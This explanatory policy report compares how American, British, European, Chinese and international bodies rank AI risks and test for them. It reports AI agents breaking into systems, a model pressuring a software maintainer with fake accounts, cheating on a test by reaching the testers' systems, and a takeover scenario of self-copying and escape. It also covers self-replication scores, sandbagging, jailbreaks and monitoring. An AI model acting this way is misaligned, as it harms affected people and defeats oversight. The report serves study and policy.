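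On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Many arguments about takeover concern superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but in official American documents the term now also covers ordinary AI such as spam filters. A search of federal documents for "risks of super intelligence" will return many results unrelated to takeover, and officials who want to discuss AI beyond human ability need another name for it.

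### CAISSI's decline and the new Super Intelligence Force

The accord might matter more if a well-resourced public body were checking on it. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. CAISSI is the obvious candidate, but it was in poor condition. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Shulman and Thornley's proposed package would spend up to $10 billion on AI safety over ten years, up to a hundred times as much per year, although it would fund research as well as testing.

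In April 2026 CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre would be testing, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In November NIST did release draft guidance on measuring uplift, but it is about misuse.

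Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money, and both groups could turn out to be right. The halt in publication makes the critics' worry harder to dismiss, because outsiders can't compare what the testers found with what officials later announce.

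A new body, the Super Intelligence Force, has meanwhile taken over the public role. Trump announced it on 4 October (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its heads are director of national intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency for consumer protection and competition. The Force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The choice of leaders suggests an interest in foreign threats and the AI market, though it doesn't prevent the Force from studying loss of control.

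The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and is also meant to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement, but it could be due as late as early March if they began when Trump formally established the Force. The White House said by 8 November that he had done so. Trump has also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a separate report on risks.

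### Loss of control as a problem of computer security

American executive policy now covers loss of control, but chiefly as a matter of computer security. The administration accepts that a model can do damage that nobody intended. It has asked companies to prevent the kind of damage that occurred in summer 2026, when agents entered systems they weren't supposed to. The June order, CAISSI's mandate and the accord's layers of control contain nothing about extinction or AI systems gaining lasting power over people.

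There is a reasonable case for this narrow approach. Officials can recognise a break-in, auditors can look for one in a company's records, and people can agree that it shouldn't happen without accepting a theory about superintelligent machines. Preventing break-ins would also help against some takeovers. In the takeover scenario described earlier, the model begins by copying itself to outside machines, and a company that reliably stopped unintended access might prevent the later steps.

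The later stages of that scenario, in which firms and ministries come to depend on the model, would be harder to detect because they need not involve hacking and some would look like commercial success. The NSA's benchmark measures part of one of the conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues list, a model's capabilities. The accord leaves it to the company that built a model to address the model's propensity to act against people's wishes. Neither document limits how much access a company may deliberately give its own models, which is a large part of a model's opportunity to escape human control.

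The government would also depend on companies to tell it about the next escape. None of the accord's four layers requires companies to report escapes to a federal office, and the American incidents became public because the developers chose to disclose them. FRONTIER's July text would have made such reports compulsory, but it is not law.

Officials may be more worried than these documents show. The White House has kept its review framework private and the NSA's benchmark is classified, so either could include tests that aren't in the June order. Officials may also discuss takeover privately to avoid alarming voters or investors. But someone would have to test for it, and the only federal body with a public mandate to test commercial AI has a small budget, no permanent director and an instruction to focus on risks it can demonstrate. On the looser reading of that instruction, the summer's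 incidents demonstrated a risk of loss of control, but as of late November NIST had not added it to CAISI's list of examples.

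## Priorities in Britain, the European Union, China and international bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute dropped "safety" from its name before its American counterpart did, but it still studies loss of control. The European Union's official code requires developers who follow it to assess four risks, including loss of control. China's government has published the bluntest warning of the three, in voluntary guidance.

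### Britain: a new name and much the same research

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the change of name, lists six kinds of risk:

- cyber misuse, including attacks on critical national infrastructure
- dual-use science, meaning scientific skill that could serve medicine or help someone make a weapon
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems that escalate "out of control" or do harm "without meaningful human oversight"
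- societal resilience, which covers the effects of widespread everyday use
- human influence, meaning manipulation and deception.

The institute says it chooses risks that could cause "severe and widespread harm" or threaten national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't distinguish between disasters that humanity could recover from and those it couldn't. Its plans for autonomous systems do mention permanence, since researchers want to know whether models would attempt to "permanently circumvent human control". That is close to the definition of a takeover, but the agenda presents it as a tendency to measure and doesn't predict that it will happen.

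The team on autonomous systems borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. In fault tree analysis, for example, engineers start with a disaster and work backwards to the failures that would have to combine to cause it. The team applies this reasoning to a model that escapes its developer, then designs tests for each skill the model would need. It also studies whether a model could hide those skills.

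The work on societal resilience examines risks that American catastrophe laws leave out. Researchers look for over-reliance on AI, unstable markets caused by interacting agents, and dangers from embedding AI in critical infrastructure. These resemble the small disruptions in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative harm.

The new name did bring some changes. In February 2025 the government announced a criminal misuse team, to work jointly with the Home Office, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It made no similar cut to research on loss of control. A description of the AI Security Institute from June 2026 gives seven examples of its research areas. Three concern loss of control:

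- alignment (whether systems behave as intended)
- control (how to oversee systems that may be misaligned)
- autonomy (whether systems can copy themselves, conduct AI research or evade attempts to control them).

Two others, cyber misuse and safeguards, are mainly about misuse.

A list of examples is poor evidence of how many people work on each subject. The institute also omits the details of its dual-use science from its published agenda, so outsiders can't compare its effort on biology with its effort on loss of control. It might have done even more on loss of control under its old name. But the public record fits a change in how ministers described the institute much better than a retreat from work on loss of control.

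### Britain's money and its missing powers

The institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and early access to leading models. It also has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished *New York Times* article, put the government's total backing at £360 million. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos.

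It has no regulatory power, however, and its researchers don't receive information about how companies train their leading models. The lack of training information matters more for loss of control than for misuse. A tester can learn a good deal about misuse from outside by asking a model the questions an attacker would ask. Tests may not reveal a hidden goal, so someone looking for one would want to know what the developer rewarded during training.

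In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, along with larger sums for defence against particular threats:

| Recipient | Amount | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Misuse and loss of control |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Biological threats |
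| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Cyberattacks |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyberattacks |

Biology and cyber defence therefore receive £295 million of their own, while research on loss of control has to share the institute's £120 million. The biosecurity money pays for a laboratory, pathogen surveillance and medical countermeasures, all of them expensive and some of them useful in a natural epidemic. No equivalent equipment can be bought against a takeover, so the amounts do not show how ministers rank the dangers. Shulman and Thornley's package is just as lopsided, although they took AI to be the largest of the risks.

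### The warning of November 2026

On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who asked them to publish the letter. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but added that they remained "highly uncertain". According to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they were concerned because AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the prospect of systems that improve themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The directors also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

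The letter is strong evidence that officials were still interested in loss of control after the name change. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the quoted passages refer to "potentially significant consequences for harm", which a minister could read as a series of bad accidents or as the end of human rule.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee the next day that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and four guardrails that Britain wants other countries to accept:

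1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The first guardrail is about loss of control, and misuse appears in the last. In 2025 all the examples ministers gave were of misuse, so the emphasis has shifted a lot in less than two years. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

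British law has not moved as far. On cyberattacks, the government plans to pass a bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would raise fines for those that neglect security. On loss of control, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, had already asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

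An ordinary explanation for the difference is that hospitals and power companies operate in Britain, where Parliament can easily regulate them, while most frontier developers train their models elsewhere. Cyberattacks are also already hurting people. Burnham said that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI had apparently helped someone attack the work and pensions ministry. But a government that thinks AI may soon escape human control has an obvious reason to want legal powers before that happens.

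### The European Union's four named risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk. That term is broad enough to cover almost any large harm, so the EU has a more detailed guide, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that developers must assess if they sign it:

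- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- cyber offence, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks that their models might pose.

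The Code treats loss of control as a danger in its own right. Developers must consider whether people might lose the ability to direct a model at all, whereas in California they must consider whether an escaped model might do enough damage to meet the state's minimum. The Code's approach covers a takeover in which nobody dies, but also much smaller failures. Its four headings don't distinguish between a model that engineers lose control of for a week and one they lose control of permanently.

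Developers don't have to sign the Code. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. But the Act still binds developers whose models pose systemic risk, which it presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A company that rejects the Code must show that it complies with the Act in another way, so the Code's list of four risks is likely to influence even companies that never accepted it.

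The Code also affects who does what inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on this subject, under which a developer has to assign four jobs:

- risk oversight
- risk ownership
- risk support and monitoring
- risk assurance.

The people who hold these jobs must have enough staff, money, information and computing power to do them. These arrangements resemble the layers of control in the White House accord, but here a public authority can ask whether they exist.

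### Enforcement by the AI Office

The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has had four main powers, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists by their place in the Act:

| Article | Power |
| --- | --- |
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
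| 92 | Evaluate a model and obtain access to it |
| 93 | Order a developer to correct a problem |
| 101 | Impose fines |

The Office can also have a model taken off the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For the largest developers, the maximum would run to billions of euros.

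These powers apply equally to all four named risks, so the Office could in principle fine a developer for a careless assessment of loss of control even if its assessment of biological weapons risk was excellent. Neither Britain's institute nor any American federal body can do this.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people, about a third of the technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. The Office can compel developers to comply, which the British institute cannot, but it has fewer people to do the testing. A small unit can check whether a developer wrote an assessment much more easily than it can find out whether the assessment is right. For biology, it can at least compare the developer's results with published uplift studies, but methods for detecting a hidden goal in a model are much less settled.

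The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This is a normal first step for a regulator, and it doesn't show which of the four risks most concerns the Office.

After the OpenAI incident, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post, and urged the Office to use its powers more actively. The Code asks signatories to report serious security breaches, including a model's exfiltration of its own weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. But the Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so a developer might argue that it need not report an escape that caused no harm. The Commission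 has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations, which could help when a company wants to keep an escape secret.

### China's warning about human survival

China's main official list of AI dangers is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A national committee on cybersecurity standards published it in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that attackers could use it against computer networks. It also describes a future in which AI systems escape human control.

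One of its principles calls for strict precautions against loss of control that threatens the survival and development of humanity. This is closer to an official warning of extinction than anything in the American, British or European mandates described so far. The principle appears in a standards committee's document among many less dramatic risks, which suggests that Chinese officials consider the idea acceptable enough to publish but doesn't show that they consider extinction likely.

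The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. China's binding rules on generative AI deal mostly with politically forbidden content and the labeling of AI-generated material. A Chinese developer can face serious consequences for political content, but it has no comparable legal duty to show that it could shut down a model that resisted. China's counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of existing research bodies and also has no regulatory power.

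China and the United States also discussed human control in 2026. After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements that followed.

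"Human control" could mean several things in these statements. In military policy it usually means that a person approves an attack, a rule designed to prevent accidents and unlawful killing. A developer would take it to mean that engineers can correct or stop a model. An officer might approve every strike that a misaligned system recommends, which could satisfy the military meaning but not the developer's. The phrase also doesn't specify which humans are in control. If a ruling group used AI to make its dictatorship impossible to overthrow, AI would still be under human control, but humanity could have lost its future. Burnham's principle has the same gap, although the British guardrails add that AI should be a force for good.

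A channel for governments to contact each other about AI incidents is probably more useful than shared wording about the risk. If an AI agent developed in one country broke into another country's power grid, officials would need to find out quickly whether it was a deliberate attack or the agent had escaped its developers' control, because mistaking a recoverable accident for an attack could start a war.

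### A call for mandatory testing

The incidents of summer 2026 also prompted a joint statement from other governments. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued on 21 September, noted that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and "exploiting vulnerabilities". *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the statement. They asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

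This demand comes from governments that mostly have no frontier developer of their own. It creates no duty by itself, and it came eight days before the White House chose a voluntary accord with the companies. But its opening argument is about what AI systems did without a malicious user, behaviour that most governments in 2023 could only discuss as a future possibility.

### How scientists weigh the evidence

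The Bletchley summit also led governments to commission the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and 29 national governments back. Its 2026 edition sorts dangers by cause into malicious use (including cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation), malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks (including effects on jobs and people's autonomy). Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence for each but make no policy recommendations.

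A second document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), followed in July 2026 and was written for people who fund and carry out research. It drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office, American developers, and Chinese universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. All contributed as individuals, so the text doesn't bind their governments or employers.

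Neither document ranks the dangers outright. Both contain enough about the evidence to compare them:

| Danger | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Casper and Mindermann, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI, mostly to work faster or on a larger scale | Discoveries of flaws in some critical software have risen by more than 1,000 per cent, and many scientists expect disruption within months |
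| Biological weapons | Models supply much of the knowledge, but studies of uplift disagree | Several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk, and a major attack may be possible "within months or years" |
| Loss of control | Systems show warning signs in experiments but lack the capabilities for severe cases | Behaviour that undermines control is "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" |

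The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because investigators have real cases to study. The evidence on biological weapons consists mainly of tests and expert judgement. Failing to rule out a high risk is not the same as finding one, and a developer's caution may partly reflect how hard the tests are to run. The evidence for severe loss of control is the most indirect, because it depends on what future systems will be able to do.

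Ranking risks by strength of evidence would therefore put cyberattacks first and takeover last, while ranking them by the worst possible outcome could reverse the order. A policymaker who asks scientists for the "best-supported" risks will hear mostly about disasters that humanity could survive, partly because those are the kind that leave records.

The two documents also suggest that the kind of evidence on loss of control is changing. Bengio and colleagues mostly described experiments. By July, Casper and Mindermann were treating models' awareness of tests as an everyday obstacle for testers and an early warning of worse problems. They added that developers now use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, so human staff may struggle to check that supervision. The summer's break-ins became public at about the same time. These developments give researchers something to measure, but they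 don't show that a takeover is close.

The Singapore document lists loss of control as one of seven policy areas, alongside subjects such as child safety and mental health. Its proposed research on loss of control includes finding out whether AI supervisors are trustworthy, defining clear red lines, and giving outside authorities some knowledge of how companies use their most capable models internally. For biology, the priorities are uplift studies, filters on training data and screening of DNA orders.

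The executive summary and the policy priorities don't mention extinction, largely because the document covers technical research and aims to record points on which its contributors agree. The contributors don't all dismiss the possibility, since Bengio, who sits on the steering committee, signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

### The network of safety institutes

Nine countries and the EU set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which removed "safety" from an official name for the third time that year.

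The new title describes a method and names no danger. That suits a group whose American member has instructions to focus on demonstrable risks and whose British member studies permanent loss of human control. The members can agree on how to run a test and report its results without agreeing on which dangers to worry about. However, a network organised around measurement may favour the dangers that are easiest to measure, which at present are mostly forms of misuse.

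### The mandates compared

The table covers the risks that each text names in its mandate, list of priorities or main findings. A "no" under extinction means that those parts contain neither the word nor a close equivalent. Officials may still worry about extinction in private.

| Body or text | Biology | Cyber | Loss of control | Extinction | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States: CAISSI's mandate | Yes | Yes | No | No | Voluntary testing, with $10 million a year |
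| Britain: AI Security Institute's research agenda | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Research and voluntary testing, with £66 million a year before the October 2026 increase |
| European Union: General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | One way to meet legal duties, which the AI Office can enforce with fines |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Close: threats to human survival | Guidance without penalties |
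| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a result that some experts consider plausible | Evidence for governments, without recommendations |
| Singapore Consensus 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Research priorities that bind nobody |

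## Which tests each kind of scenario calls for

Even when a mandate specifies a danger, testers still have to work out which experiments would reveal it. Misuse calls for uplift studies and attempts to get past the model's safeguards. For takeover, testers want to know whether the model could work alone long enough to escape its developer's control and stay out of it, and whether it would do so given the chance.

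### Biological uplift trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone on five stand-in tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI models blocked. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

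Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI tended to get further before they stalled, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

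So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6 to 12 per cent. That would be expensive, since the trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions.

Bad advice from the models explains part of the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 study for the biosecurity group SecureBio, working with RAND. In one task, only 29 of the 77 people with AI had reached the practical stage with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. This suggests that hands-on skill was less of a barrier than the headline figures implied, though the 29 may have been more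 able than the rest. Models released in 2026 no longer make the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured uplift at an earlier stage, when people plan the work on paper. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which covers two years of testing, found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan, compared with people using the internet alone. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded (a made-up figure), their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a success rate of 54 per cent, which is 2.7 times as high.

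AISI also says that in its internal studies, novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It has published few details. The link with heavier use may only mean that persistent people ask more questions, and Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task where they could check. Computer-based studies cost less than laboratory trials but aren't necessarily larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten volunteers for its written and multiple-choice questions and 47 for its programming tasks.

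All these studies recruited beginners, which suits scenarios involving small groups with little training. Someone worried about a pathogen that could kill everyone would care more about how much AI helps a team of experts, because a beginner with good instructions probably couldn't make something worse than any natural disease. AISI plans to measure uplift for a range of users, but trials with experts are harder to run because there are few to recruit and they already do well without help.

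### Safeguard tests

The 2025 trial measured how much help the models could give with their filters off. How much of that help would reach an attacker depends on the safeguards. AISI tests these by having its staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. By December 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested.

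Experts were taking longer to get past models' safeguards, at least for biology. An expert needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Safeguards against other kinds of request were much weaker, and on one model they took ten minutes to get past, compared with five hours for biological requests. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break, and the developer's effort seemed to matter most. When a developer publishes the weights, users can cheaply remove the safeguards.

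Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a beginner, a small one for a hostile state, and no obstacle for a model that acts without a harmful request from anyone. The comparable safeguard against loss of control is monitoring, and testers need to know how often a monitor catches a model doing something forbidden. The monitor is usually an AI agent that reviews another agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

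### Cyber capability tests

AISI grades its cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. Also in 2025, AISI tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, the kind that typically requires more than ten years' experience. The length of cyber task that models could finish unaided, measured by how long an expert would take, was doubling roughly every eight months.

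Models did worse when they had to complete several steps in sequence. AISI built a simulated network in which a full attack has nine stages, and published results for the first three. Models increasingly managed the easiest of these but mostly failed at the other two. A low score can also reflect the tester's set-up. When AISI improved the software one model used to operate its tools, the model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points.

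These scores are more than a year old and predate Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills alarmed the US government. The government's newer benchmark is classified. The scores also don't measure harm. Hacking a hospital kills people only if it disables something they need and nobody can restore it in time, so anyone estimating deaths has to study hospitals as well as models.

The AI Security Institute's research agenda includes a cyber version of the biology trials, comparing how well less skilled people attack computer systems with a model and with only the internet. Such a trial would miss part of the danger because an agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, whereas in biology a person has to do the physical work. When the agent does much of the work, testing it alone is more informative than testing the person using it.

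Cyber tests also matter for takeover scenarios, because a model that can break into a hospital's network may be able to escape from its developer's. The institute's autonomous systems team plans to work with its cyber team to test whether a model could attack a developer's computers well enough to take the weights.

### How long a model can work alone

Both scenarios also require AI to work unsupervised for long periods. In the midwinter cyberattack, agents search many networks at once with little human direction. In the takeover scenario, a model has to earn money, run copies of itself and deal with people for months.

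The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of tasks and then had models attempt the same ones. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

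where t is how long the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon measures how hard a task a model can manage, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

In that paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

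A 50 per cent success rate may be more useful to a criminal than to a model trying to escape. A criminal whose attack fails can try another target, but a failed escape could expose the model, so it might get only one attempt. If β is 1 (an illustrative value), a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of up to about seven hours, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to 16 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon therefore makes an escape that has to work first time look much closer than it is, unless the model can make many quiet attempts.

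Statisticians have found problems with the measure but not with the direction of the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent however the analysis was done. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

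The larger doubt is whether test results carry over to real work, which is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Results on METR's own new tasks also support this doubt. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

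These results are more reassuring about takeover than about cyberattacks. Models have improved fastest on tasks with checkable results, and an agent trying to break into a network can tell immediately whether it has succeeded. Gaining lasting influence over firms and governments would require a lot of judgement about people, with slow and ambiguous feedback.

### Self-replication and automated AI research

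AISI tests directly for some of the skills a model would need to escape. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes simplified tasks in four areas, and gives the best score by any model in each, from the third quarter of 2025:

| Skill | Best score |
| --- | --- |
| Obtaining a model's weights | 80% |
| Obtaining computing power | 84% |
| Installing a copy on new computers | 46% |
| Keeping that copy running | 70% |

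Across 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60 per cent.

An escaping model would need all four skills in sequence. If the scores were independent probabilities and one model had all the best ones, its chance of completing the sequence would be 0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70, or about 22 per cent. This is a rough illustration, and a real escape would be harder because the test tasks are simplified and the model would also have to go unnoticed. AISI judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. But weakness in any one skill can prevent an escape, so a sharp improvement in installing copies would matter more than the same improvement in obtaining computing power.

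Testers also want to know how much AI speeds up the making of better AI, because faster progress leaves less time to find a hidden goal or repair a weak monitor. METR adapted the uplift trial to measure this. In the pilot for its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program used in training models. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with working without AI. It also covered only one task, which had a clear score.

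An uplift trial can therefore provide evidence about takeover, even though the people receiving help are researchers doing their jobs. It can't show whether the resulting systems would turn against anyone.

METR also assessed a whole company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff saw confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), METR's staff estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In response, Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, predicted that a system able to replace a company's human researchers would probably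 arrive in 2027.

Outsiders can't check much of this. To keep details from competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says some of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. An uplift trial in biology can publish how many people succeeded while withholding dangerous specifics, but here the numbers are commercially valuable. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement for one of the measures that matter most for takeover.

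### What models do when they have a choice

In December 2025, AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. It also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Models could do this when told to, but an automated search of more than 2,700 test transcripts found no model reasoning openly about underperforming without being told to. A few models recognized that they were being tested and behaved differently.

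Some of the best evidence from 2026 came from tests designed to measure something else. The British incident in July began as a cyber capability test. In the most serious case, as AISI (2026) recounts, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. No harm resulted. In another case, AISI had made a cyber test impossible to solve by setting it up wrongly. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's testing systems, and this set off a security alert.

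A hard cyber test puts a model under pressure to succeed and gives it powerful tools, so it is a good way to see whether the model stays within limits. An institute whose mandate covers only misuse could therefore come across evidence about loss of control. It would need staff who recognised that evidence and had permission to follow it up.

AISI followed this up in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less prominently.

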